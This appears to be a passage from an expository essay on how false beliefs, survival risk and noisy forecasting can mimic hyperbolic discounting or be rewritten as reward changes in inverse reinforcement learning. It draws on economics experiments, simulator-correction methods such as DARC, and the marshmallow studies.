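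Asking the question again when the later date arrives gives better evidence. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) had students at the University of British Columbia choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, both for payments starting immediately and for payments starting four or five weeks later. When that later date came, they chose again between the later pair of payments. More than half of the 176 students analysed were time consistent, but about a quarter of the consistent students had been more or less patient about immediate payments than about later ones. About half of the inconsistent students had shown no such difference in the first session. A reversal within one session is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will abandon a plan. Halevy suggests that some consistent students may have treated every future payment as risky, which can look like hyperbolic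 discounting.

Even a change of plan may have an explanation other than hyperbolic discounting. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only 20% chose it on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that time-consistent people could produce these figures. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack on the day by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance of preferring the healthy one by 5 units. People who don't yet know which they will prefer should choose the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know a week in advance and the rest do, about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% on the day.

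Strack and Taubinsky prove that, when people have a single favourite and like other options less the further they are from it, such data can reject time consistency only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options. Experiments rarely find this. A better test is to ask how much money, paid much later, people would give up for their preferred snack. The working-paper version gives the example of someone who would pay $1 in advance for the healthy snack. On the day, this person would pay $5 for it with probability 0.2 and $1 to avoid it with probability 0.8, an average of 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20. The fall from $1 to $0.20 is inconsistent if the value of later money has not changed.

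### Would a reward for commitment explain the rest?

An agent that expects to change its mind may pay to prevent the change. Strotz chose to receive his nine-month salary over twelve months, although he could have earned interest on it. Suppose the gym also sells a binding membership, which forces the buyer to exercise. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 extra for this membership, because it makes the original plan possible. The agent's exponential imitation values the binding membership at −1 − 25.2 + 24.3 = −1.9, so the imitation would refuse it at the normal price.

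But the new membership is a new action, so we can choose a reward for it too. If signing the binding contract has a reward of 1.9 instead of −1, the imitation values it at 1, as the sophisticated agent does. A liking for commitment therefore explains the purchase equally well.

Varying the contract can help separate the two explanations. The sophisticated agent would pay nothing for a contract that stopped it exercising, whereas an agent that simply likes signing contracts might accept either. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. Accepting a contract had little association with measures of time inconsistency, and information that made people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for contracts. These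 results fit a liking for contracts, or careless decisions, better than a wish to exercise more. Strotz points out that people facing an uncertain future will pay to keep their options open, so low demand does not prove consistency either.

### Tests when nobody sees the plan

Outside experiments, an observer usually sees what people do but not what they planned. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, worked out which choices naive and sophisticated agents could make when their plans are not observed. An earlier test by Blow, Browning and Crawford checked whether a person's spending satisfied the equations that describe a sophisticated agent's best choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid showed that this test is too easy to pass. Under some patterns of prices, any spending passes, and the preferences the test recovers may not produce the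 observed spending.

Their own tests compare choices from several sets of options. Suppose two gyms both offer swimming and weights, and one also has a bar this week while the other has it next week. Each week, a person chooses the gym without the bar and swims. If there are no ties, this person cannot be naive. Anything a naive person planned to do at the gym they chose this week, they could also plan to do there next week, when they preferred the other gym. The same argument applies in reverse, so the two choices would contradict each other. A sophisticated agent could make both choices to avoid the temptation of the bar.

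Now replace the bar with a yoga class, and suppose the person always goes to whichever gym has the class that week but ends up swimming. A naive agent could do this, because it may plan to take the class each time. A sophisticated agent could not, because it would know that it was going to swim at whichever gym it chose, and would have no reason to prefer a different one each week.

A time-consistent agent with fixed preferences over gyms and activities could not make either pair of choices. But if the reward can depend on what else a gym offers, a time-consistent agent could make these choices because it dislikes gyms with bars or likes gyms with yoga classes.

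## How can a false belief be written as a change of reward?

A discount factor multiplies the value of every possible next state by the same number, while a belief gives each next state its own weight. Both act on the same term of the Bellman equation, so we can also write a change of belief as a change of reward. Economists and philosophers first noticed this problem in single choices, where it makes people's beliefs hard to infer from their bets.

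### Probability times utility

In a single choice under uncertainty, an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility:

Σ p(s) u(s,x),

where s is a way the world might turn out, p(s) is its probability, and u(s,x) is the utility of what the option gives in that case, x. Decision theorists call s a state, although the agent doesn't act in it as it would in an MDP. Each term of the sum is a product. If we replace p(s) by another probability q(s) and multiply the utility by p(s)/q(s), every product stays the same. An agent with the new belief and the new utility will therefore make the same choice from any set of options.

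Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome who may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If she buys it, she gains $90,000 if he stays paralysed and loses $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her probability of recovery must be 0.9, since 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. But she may value money more if he recovers. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, her probability of recovery is 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 × 10,000 = 0.9 × 90,000.

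The difficulty arises because an extra dollar is worth a different amount to her depending on whether he recovers. Her wish for him to recover doesn't cause it, because adding a fixed amount of utility to every outcome in one state raises the value of all her options equally.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem solves this problem only if we assume that utility does not depend on the state. Savage listed conditions on choices under which an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, and with that assumption the probability of each event is unique. Two of the conditions, P3 and P4, require roughly that a better prize is better in every state, and that the event someone prefers to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. The rewritten agent makes the same choices as the original, so it satisfies the conditions too. The economist Edi Karni calls the assumption about utility a convention,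 because it does not follow from Savage's conditions.

Even this convention can give more than one answer. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, describes an example based on work by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, adapted here to the weather. Suppose an agent is indifferent between receiving a euro if it rains and a euro if it stays dry. A dollar will be worth one euro if it rains and two euros if it stays dry. An analyst who assumes that the utility of a euro doesn't depend on the weather will infer that the agent gives rain a probability of 1/2. An analyst who makes the same assumption about dollars will infer a probability of 1/3, because the agent values a dollar if it stays dry twice as much as a dollar if it rains. The agent's bets can't show which analyst is right.

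Robert Aumann raised the problem in letters to Savage, using a story much like the one about the wife. Savage agreed it was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Attempts to recover the belief

Someone who only wants to predict the wife's insurance choices can ignore the problem, because every pair of belief and utility that fits her choices gives the same predictions about insurance. Tsakas points out that her actual belief matters for other predictions, such as whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

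Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 to study agents who can influence what happens. Suppose there are two states, and the agent can leave the probability of the first at 0.5 or raise it to 0.8 at no cost. To rewrite the agent's beliefs, we multiply its probabilities for the first state by some number x and those for the second by y, and divide the utilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities still have to add up to 1, whichever option the agent takes:

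0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.

The only solution is x = y = 1, so no other belief fits. With more states, the agent needs more ways to influence them for its beliefs to be unique. Baccelli proves that they are unique if the agent's options include as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. The proof assumes that utility does not depend on the combination of option and state. It also works for some agents who can't influence events and don't maximise ordinary expected utility, such as an agent that considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst one. For an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who can't influence events, the beliefs are still not unique.

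Other proposals need unusual data. Karni and others asked people to make hypothetical choices under probabilities that the researcher specifies. Karni also suggested making the stakes so large that they outweigh anything else the person could gain or lose, which would be very expensive. Lu (2019) used many repeated choices made after different signals, which a husband's illness can't provide because it happens only once. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that many probabilities fit and give economic reasons for selecting one. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution needs information about preferences that goes beyond choices.

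Tsakas instead uses a second uncertain event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the wife learns that her husband is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he received. Bets about the treatment, settled separately for each outcome of his illness, therefore reveal her beliefs in the usual way. Suppose these bets show that she gives a probability of 0.8 to his having had the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 if he does not. Her overall probability for the drug has to be 0.5, so her probability r of recovery in the trial must satisfy

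0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.25. The probability that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of receiving the placebo gives 0.1. The placebo does nothing, so this is also her belief about his recovery without the trial.

A standard way to elicit beliefs is to pay people more for accurate forecasts. If the wife held the same belief of 0.1, and money were worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovered, she would maximise her expected utility by reporting 0.9. The proxy avoids this error, but only works if she believes that the drug makes a difference and doesn't care about the treatment for reasons besides his recovery, such as side effects. If she gave the drug the same probability whether or not he recovered, the equation for r would have no unique solution.

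### Beliefs in a sequence of choices

Drèze's argument doesn't identify the agent's belief in an MDP, even though actions affect which state comes next, because a reward function can give every action its own number. The same is true of a single choice if utility can depend on the option as well as the state. Separate rewards also make it simpler to rewrite a false belief as a change of reward, because we can add a correction to each action separately, whereas in a bet one utility function has to work for every option, so we rescale it.

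Consider an agent with belief P₁, reward R and discount factor γ, and let V and Q be its optimal state and action values. An agent with belief P₂ has the same action values if its reward is

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ(E₁[V(s′)] − E₂[V(s′)]),

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state under the two beliefs. To check this, put Q into the second agent's Bellman equation:

R′(s,a) + γE₂[V(s′)] = R(s,a) + γE₁[V(s′)] = Q(s,a).

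As with discount factors, the match is exact when γ is below 1, and for a softmax agent that accounts for the noise in its own later choices, the smoothed value replaces V.

In the prize example, where the agent with the false belief gives the larger prize a probability of 8/9 instead of 1, the correction for waiting is

0.9 × (8/9 × 1.2 − 1.2) = −0.12,

the same penalty as in the first section.

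The correction depends only on differences in value between next states. If all the next states are worth the same, the correction is 0, because it makes no difference which one the agent expects. An agent that is too pessimistic about an action seems to dislike it, and one that is too optimistic seems to enjoy it.

The correction contains V, so we again have to recompute the correction when the stakes change. If both prizes become ten times larger, the penalty for waiting must grow from 0.12 to 1.2.

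If the two agents differ in both discount factor and belief, the reward is

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ₁E₁[V(s′)] − γ₂E₂[V(s′)].

The added terms subtract the discounted future value that the second agent would calculate and add the one that the first agent calculates. When the two agents have the same beliefs, this reduces to the discount-to-reward formula.

Suppose one agent makes both mistakes in the prize example, using γ = 0.8 and thinking the prize arrives with probability 8/9. It values waiting at 0.8 × 8/9 × 1.2, or about 0.853. The correct value is 1.08, so the equivalent penalty is about 0.227. This is less than the sum of the two separate penalties, 0.24, because doubting that the prize will arrive lowers the agent's value of waiting by less when it already discounts the prize more heavily.

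### Rewards that depend on what happens next

So far the correction has been a single number for each state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, there are many ways to make the same correction.

Suppose an action leads either to state A, worth 10, or to state B, worth 0, and γ = 0.9. An agent gives A a probability of 0.5, and we want it to value the action as if that probability were 0.8. The formula gives a bonus of 0.9 × (8 − 5) = 2.7 for taking the action. Alternatively, we can use the ratio from the single choice, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Reaching A is worth 9 after discounting, and 1.6 × 9 = 14.4, so the agent needs a bonus of 14.4 − 9 = 5.4 on reaching A. Since it expects to reach A half the time, this bonus is also worth 2.7 on average.

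Switching between these two bonuses is an example of next-state redistribution. Any other pair of payments that averages 2.7 under the agent's belief would also work. The choice starts to matter if the belief changes.

| Agent's probability of A | Average bonus if paid for the action | Average bonus if paid on reaching A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 0 |

If the reward can depend only on the state and action, this ambiguity disappears. Each action then has a single reward, so its average cannot stay the same if the reward changes. Skalse and Abate point out that earlier analyses of IRL missed this ambiguity because they restricted the reward in this way. In Ng and Russell's original paper, the reward depends only on the state, and in Cao and colleagues (2021), it depends only on the state and action.

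An analyst who knows the agent's belief can always replace a reward that depends on the next state with its average, but that average depends on the belief. If the agent gets 5.4 for reaching A and the analyst records this as 2.7 for the action, the analyst's prediction will be wrong once the agent learns that A is certain. Assuming that rewards depend only on states and actions is therefore similar to assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state.

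Restricting the reward further can reveal some false beliefs. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose environment responds differently from the expert's, for example because the expert drove a different car. The paper lets the reward depend only on the state, because how good an action is depends on how the environment responds to it. Suppose a softmax agent usually presses the left of two buttons that do the same thing. It may enjoy pressing the left button, or it may falsely believe that button works better. If rewards can depend only on the state, an agent with a correct belief would press each button half the time, so the remaining explanation is the false belief.

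### Agents that learn

When an agent learns, its belief changes with experience, so the equivalent reward has to change too. Suppose the agent in the prize example counts past cases to estimate the chance that the larger prize arrives. It starts as if it had seen the prize arrive 8 times out of 9. Then it watches other people wait, and the prize arrives every time. After n arrivals, its estimate is (8 + n)/(9 + n), and the equivalent penalty for an agent that knows the prize is certain is 1.08/(9 + n).

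| Arrivals seen | Estimated chance | Value of waiting | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/9 | 0.960 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 12/13 | 0.997 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 13/14 | 1.003 | 0.077 |

After five arrivals the agent starts to wait, although it faces the same two prizes as before. As with the resolute agent in the previous section, a fixed reward could fit both choices only if it made them equally valuable.

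The model that Tětek and colleagues use allows for this, because beliefs and utilities in it can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The formula works as before, with a history h in place of the state:

R′(h,a) = R(h,a) + γ(E₁[V(h′)] − E₂[V(h′)]),

where h′ is the history after the next observation. Tětek and colleagues require utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and the new reward may fall outside this range. But it is bounded, so we can bring it back into range by adding a constant and rescaling, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

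Often the agent needs only a summary of the history. In the counting example, only the number of arrivals matters, so we can include that number in the state and use the ordinary formula.

An agent that plans to learn may also give up some reward for information, for example by waiting once to see whether the prize arrives. An agent that already knows whether it will arrive has no reason to do this, so to imitate the learner it needs a reward that makes it act as if it were curious.

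### When one belief rules an event out

The ratio p(s)/q(s) causes problems when either probability is 0. If the original agent thinks a state is possible and the new agent does not, the rewriting fails, because no finite utility can make the new agent take account of what it would receive there. If only the new agent thinks the state is possible, it must have the same utility for every outcome there, because the original agent ignores what it would receive in that state. Tsakas avoids both cases by assuming that the agent gives every state a positive probability.

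The sequential formula contains no ratio, so it still works. In the prize example, one agent gives a 1/9 probability to the prize not arriving and the other rules this out, but the penalty for waiting is still 0.12. Now suppose the agent receives a consolation prize of 0.3 if the larger prize fails to arrive. The doubtful agent values waiting at 0.96 + 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.3 = 0.99, so the correct penalty is 0.09. The ratio method multiplies the value of the larger prize by 8/9 and gives a penalty of 0.12. This is 0.03 too high because the method omits the consolation prize, which is paid only in an outcome that the certain agent thinks impossible.

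An agent that learns by Bayes' rule cannot update on an observation to which it gave probability 0, because that would mean dividing by 0. Tětek and colleagues therefore require beliefs to give every observation a positive probability. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can continue after an event to which it gave probability 0, since its belief specifies what follows from every state, including states it did not expect to reach. Experimenters can also design tasks in which such events do not occur. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated medical task in which the transition probabilities and discount factor change, but the same transitions remain possible.

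### Correcting a simulator through the reward

Robots often train in simulators that get some of the physics wrong. We could correct for this by treating the simulator as P₂ and the real world as P₁ in the formula. But the correction contains V, the optimal value in the real world, which nobody knows before solving the real task.

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a correction that does not need V. Their method, Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC), adds

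Δr = log P_real(s′|s,a) − log P_sim(s′|s,a)

to the reward during training in the simulator. A transition that is equally likely in both gets no correction, one that is half as likely in reality gets −0.69, and one that is impossible in reality gets an infinite penalty. The formula comes from asking for behaviour in the simulator that earns a high reward and would also be likely under the real dynamics.

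DARC estimates Δr with two classifiers, so it does not have to model the physics. One classifier takes a state, an action and the next state, and estimates the probability that they came from the simulator rather than the real world. The other does the same without the next state. The difference between their log-odds is an estimate of Δr. Without the second classifier, a transition could look simulated only because the robot visits that state more often in the simulator, and DARC did considerably worse.

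This correction does not reproduce the choices of an agent with the correct belief. In the example with states A and B, suppose the probability of A is 0.5 in the simulator and 0.8 in reality. Then Δr is log 1.6 = 0.47 at A and log 0.4 = −0.92 at B, which average to −0.22 in the simulator, whereas the exact correction is a bonus of 2.7. The average of Δr over the simulator's transitions is never positive, so DARC discourages actions whose effects differ between the simulator and reality, even when the real effects are better.

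To prove their guarantee, Eysenbach and colleagues therefore assume that the best real-world policy also does well in the simulator. If that policy's expected rewards in reality and in the simulator differ by no more than some bound, the policy that DARC finds falls short of it in reality by at most twice that bound. Both policies are scored with a bonus for acting randomly. They also assume that every transition possible in reality is possible in the simulator, though the reverse need not hold.

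The experiments with DARC used simulated robots, with a second simulation, the target environment, standing in for the real world. In three tasks, the robot had a joint that worked in training but not in the target environment. These robots were an arm, a two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant". In a fourth task, the runner faced an obstacle that was missing from training. In three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat an agent trained directly in the target environment, with a tenth to a fifth of the experience there. Fine-tuning an ordinary agent in the target environment did as well as DARC in two of the tasks. DARC worked best when the training simulation allowed many ways to complete a task and only some of them failed in the target environment.

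Later methods keep the penalty but measure the mismatch differently. *DADiff* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward r − λd(s,a,s′), where d measures the mismatch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute d, it trains a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in steps, on next states from the target environment, then measures how poorly the model removes noise added to a next state from the simulator. Since d is never negative, DADiff also cannot give a bonus for an action that works better in reality than in the simulator. It outperformed earlier methods in tests with changes to joints, limb sizes, friction and gravity.

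Chen and colleagues found that earlier methods that change the reward did better on some tasks and worse on others than methods that select data. They therefore also built a version of DADiff that leaves the reward unchanged and trains only on the simulated transitions with the smallest mismatch.

Other recent methods correct the training data. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) takes recorded transitions between states, replaces each action with one that better fits the target dynamics, and adjusts the reward to match. *Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (2026) transforms the simulator's transitions to resemble the target environment's, which corrects the false belief itself.

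## When does a belief look the same as impatience?

We can rewrite any false belief as a change of reward, but the size of the change depends on what the agent stands to gain. No change of reward is needed if the agent believes that every step carries the same risk of everything ending. It then behaves exactly like a more impatient agent, one with the same rewards but a lower discount factor, as long as the end is worth 0 and the agent can't affect the risk.

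### A risk of everything ending

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ believes that the process continues after each step with probability δ. Otherwise everything ends, and the end is worth 0. Its Bellman equation is

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ(δE[V(s′)] + (1 − δ) × 0) = R(s,a) + γδE[V(s′)],

where the average runs over the states that can follow if the process continues. An agent that expects no such end but has a discount factor of γδ has exactly the same equation, so it has the same action values.

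The two agents also agree about every policy, including suboptimal ones. A reward t steps away is weighted by γᵗ for the delay and by δᵗ for the chance that the process lasts that long, which gives a total weight of (γδ)ᵗ. The discount-to-reward formula does not guarantee this agreement, because it sometimes changes the ranking of suboptimal policies.

In the prize example, γ = 0.9 and δ = 8/9 multiply to 0.8. We had to recompute the reward penalty when the larger prize became 1.5 and took two steps to arrive, but the survival belief needs no adjustment, because 0.9² × (8/9)² × 1.5 = 0.96, the same as 0.8² × 1.5. This holds only if the agent applies the risk to every step. If it thinks the prize has an 8/9 chance of arriving however long it takes, waiting is worth 0.9² × 8/9 × 1.5 = 1.08 and the agent waits.

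A survival probability cannot be more than 1, so this kind of belief can make an agent look less patient than its discount factor implies, but never more patient.

The idea has a long history in economics. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied consumers who do not know when they will die. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, states the consumer's goal as maximising expected discounted utility over the time spent alive. Taking the expectation multiplies the discount weight at each date by the probability of being alive then. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, points out that an outside observer sees only this product. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* leaves out ordinary discounting, so only the survival probabilities reduce the weight on future utility.

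Biologists use the same reasoning for animals. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive and eat them. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the crows arrive, given that they have not come yet. If this rate is constant at r, raspberries worth V that ripen at time T are worth e^(−rT)V to the blackbird now, which is exponential discounting.

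### Why the end must be worth zero

If the end is worth z instead of 0, every action that carries the risk gains γ(1 − δ)z. In the prize example, only waiting carries the risk. With z = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.96 + 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.5 = 1.01, so the agent that believes in the risk waits, while the impatient agent still takes the 1.

Adding a constant to all the other rewards also changes how bad the end is by comparison. This makes no difference if every action carries the same risk, because the action values of both agents rise by the same amount. It matters when the agent's actions affect the risk.

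Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 1 at every step and believes each step has a 1/9 chance of ending everything. It values its future at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, but would value it at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 without the risk, so it would give up as much as 5 units of reward for permanent protection. If we add 1 to every reward, it would give up as much as 10. If protection requires giving up 7 units, the agent refuses it with the original rewards and accepts it with the larger ones. An agent with γ = 0.8 that sees no risk would never give up reward for protection.

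### When the agent does not know the risk

A known, constant hazard rate produces exponential discounting. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed that an unknown hazard rate can produce hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the hazard rate λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). If the hazard rate is λ, the reward lasts until time t with probability e^(−λt). To find the overall probability, we average over λ:

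∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

An agent that doesn't care when it gets a reward can still have a hyperbolic discount function if it is unsure of the hazard rate, the rate at which rewards disappear. If the hazard rate is high, the reward will probably disappear early. A reward that has lasted a long time therefore probably has a low hazard rate, so waiting one more day adds little risk.

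If the reward is still available at time t, Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's density for λ by e^(−λt), which gives another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + kt). If the mean starts at k = 0.2 per day and the reward is still available after 30 days, the mean falls to 0.2/7, or about 0.029 per day.

This changes what happens in the earlier choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days.

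| | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents, on day 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Agent with fixed hyperbolic tastes, on day 30 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Agent that updates on survival, on day 30 | 100 | 106.9 |

The agent with hyperbolic tastes abandons its plan, while the agent that updates keeps to it. At time t, the updating agent gives a reward at a later time s the weight (1 + kt)/(1 + ks). This is the original weight multiplied by 1 + kt, which is the same for every s, so the agent is time consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Halevy proved more generally that, whatever the pattern of risk, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans exactly when the rest of its discounting is exponential.

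Dasgupta and Maskin argue that an agent like Sozou's should become more resolved to keep to its plan as the date approaches, because its estimate of the hazard falls. In the table, the ratio between the two payments stays at 1.07, because the agent already allowed for the update when it made the plan. But the difference between them grows from about $1 to about $7, so a softmax agent would keep to its plan more reliably.

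An observer who compares separate offers may still see an apparent reversal. If a stranger offers the agent $100 today or $110 tomorrow, the agent has no evidence about this promise and starts again at k = 0.2, so it takes the $100. Halevy gives a simple version in which some promises are good and others are worthless. Suppose one promise in ten is worthless and the agent is perfectly patient. It values $110 next week at $99, so it prefers $100 today. But it values $100 in ten weeks at $90 and $110 in eleven weeks at $99, so it prefers the later payment. When the tenth week comes and the $100 is available, the agent learns that the promise is good and still waits for the $110.

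Death is unlikely to be the risk behind hyperbolic discounting. A hazard of 20% a day is far too high to be the risk of death, and death rates rise with age after childhood, whereas hyperbolic discounting requires a hazard that seems to fall. Halevy shows that the hazard can still seem to fall if people do not know how frail they are, because surviving each year is evidence that they are robust. With an exponential prior, this requires the average hazard at the start to be higher than the rate at which ageing increases it. In one of Milevsky's examples, a 65-year-old has a death rate of about 0.8% a year, which grows by about 11% a year, so the condition fails by a wide margin.

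Doubts about whether promised payments will arrive are more plausible. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) model future payments that are not fully credible and show that the effective discount rate falls as the wait gets longer, so an observer could mistake exponential discounters for hyperbolic ones. *The anatomy of choice* warns that fitting a discount parameter to someone's choices does not reveal which beliefs produced them.

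### When the timing is uncertain

Beliefs can also cause real changes of plan. Dasgupta and Maskin consider a blackbird that knows roughly when fruit will ripen but thinks it may ripen early. Suppose raspberries worth 10 are due on day 5 and blackberries worth 12 are due on day 10. Crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day. At the outset, each crop has a 9% chance of ripening on any given day before it is due, and the bird can watch only one bush.

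On day 0, the raspberries are worth about 6.9 to the bird and the blackberries about 7.3, so it watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by day 4, the raspberries are worth about 9.1 and the blackberries about 8.6, so it switches to the raspberries. The chance of early ripening has fallen for both crops, but this matters less for the raspberries, which are due the next day anyway.

The bird gains by switching, because four days without ripe fruit have told it something new. Its tastes are the same as before.

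### Forecasts that get worse with distance

Gabaix and Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* (2022) models a perfectly patient agent that does not expect rewards to disappear. The agent acts as if it discounts the future because it finds distant events hard to judge.

Each future event has a true utility u, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σᵤ². The agent knows this distribution but not the value of u. To estimate it, the agent imagines the event, which gives it a signal s equal to u plus random noise. The noise averages zero, but its variance grows with the distance t to the event and equals σ²t. The agent then combines the signal with what it knows about such events, using Bayes' rule. Its best estimate is

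μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/σᵤ².

The noisier the signal, the more the agent relies on the average μ. The noise in s cancels out over many forecasts, so the average estimate is μ + D(t)(u − μ). If μ = 0, this is D(t)u, the true utility multiplied by a hyperbolic discount function. With α = 0.1, the agent's average estimate for an event worth 3 that is ten steps away is then 1.5.

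Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who fits a standard model of noisy choice to such agents will estimate D(t) as their discount function. The hyperbolic shape depends on the noise variance growing in proportion to how far in the future the reward is. Exponential discounting would require the variance to grow exponentially, which they consider unrealistic.

The match also depends on μ, the average value of similar events, being 0. Discounting shrinks every value towards 0, whereas noisy forecasts shrink it towards μ. If μ = 1 and α = 0.1, an event worth 0.5 looks better from ten steps away, where it seems to be worth 0.75, and an event worth −1 seems to be worth 0. Similarly, the survival belief matches discounting only if the end has value 0, because it moves values towards the value of the end.

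A distant harm can also look smaller than it is. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver sees a distant pothole that will do 4 units of damage, and avoiding it is as bad as 2 units of damage. Potholes usually do 1 unit of damage, and the noise variance is nine times the variance between potholes, so D is 1/10. The driver cares about the damage but, on average, expects only 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3 units, and so keeps going.

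Unlike Sozou's agent, these agents change their plans predictably. If the $100 and $110 payments stand for utilities that the agent has to imagine, with μ = 0 and α = 0.2 per day, the average estimates equal the values for the agent with fixed hyperbolic tastes. Most agents prefer the later reward at first, and all of them take the earlier one when it arrives. They would not pay to prevent this, because they expect their later forecasts to be better.

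The model also predicts that people will look more patient when their forecasts improve. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that more intelligent people may run more mental simulations of the future. Averaging four independent simulations divides the noise variance by four, so α would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. Experience with one kind of choice should have a similar effect, but only on choices of that kind. Time to think and high stakes should increase apparent patience, while distraction should reduce it.

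Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that fits these predictions. Monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an unfamiliar computer task, but hardly at all when researchers framed a similarly timed choice as foraging. People with higher IQ scores tend to discount less. When researchers taught older workers how delaying retirement would increase their Social Security payments, labour supply rose by four percentage points over the following year.

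The correlation with IQ could have other causes, including a real difference in patience. The monkey result is harder to explain with a single fixed discount rate, but it does not show that noisy forecasts caused the difference. The retirement study gave people new information, so it is better evidence that what people know affects how patient they appear. But the people in that study may have been wrong about the size of the payments for reasons unrelated to how far off the payments were.

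### Do people expect delayed rewards to disappear?

If doubts about delayed rewards explain hyperbolic discounting, people should report such doubts. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007), Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa found that people's estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with delay. But participants always gave these estimates after choosing between rewards, and were told to consider their earlier answers. Luhmann and Bixter argue in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences* (2014) that this procedure may have created the match between estimates and choices.

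They therefore asked students the less obvious question of how likely something was to last for another period, given how long it had already lasted. They asked this about an open seat in a college course, coupons, zoo tickets and items on sale. The same students also said how much money at an earlier date would be worth as much to them as a larger, later payment.

Among the 42 students analysed, the average estimate rose from 48% for things that had lasted a short time to 53% for things that had lasted longest. This rise fits either a hazard that falls over time or uncertainty about a constant one. Students whose estimates implied a more hyperbolic survival curve also discounted money more hyperbolically, with a correlation of 0.37. However, Luhmann and Bixter found no significant relationship between beliefs about risk and the overall discount rate.

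These results show that beliefs could justify the shape of people's discounting, but not that they cause it. The questions about risk were not about the payments the students were discounting, and a third factor could have influenced both sets of answers.

### Broken promises and marshmallows

Experiments can give stronger evidence by changing what people have reason to expect. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow immediately or wait and get two. Children who waited longer in early studies later had higher scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. Researchers often treated waiting as a measure of self-control, but waiting only makes sense if the second marshmallow is likely to arrive.

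In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) randomly assigned 28 children, aged three and a half to almost six, to a reliable or an unreliable researcher. The children first did an art project. The researcher offered them used crayons but promised better supplies if they waited, then did the same with stickers. The reliable researcher brought the better materials both times. The unreliable one came back without them, apologised, and suggested using the original crayons or sticker.

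The same researcher then gave each child a marshmallow, promised two if the child waited, and left for up to 15 minutes. Children in the unreliable group waited an average of 3 minutes and 2 seconds before tasting it, compared with 12 minutes and 2 seconds in the reliable group. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group waited the full 15 minutes, but only one of the 14 in the unreliable group did. Aslin had expected a difference of only a minute or so, according to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*.

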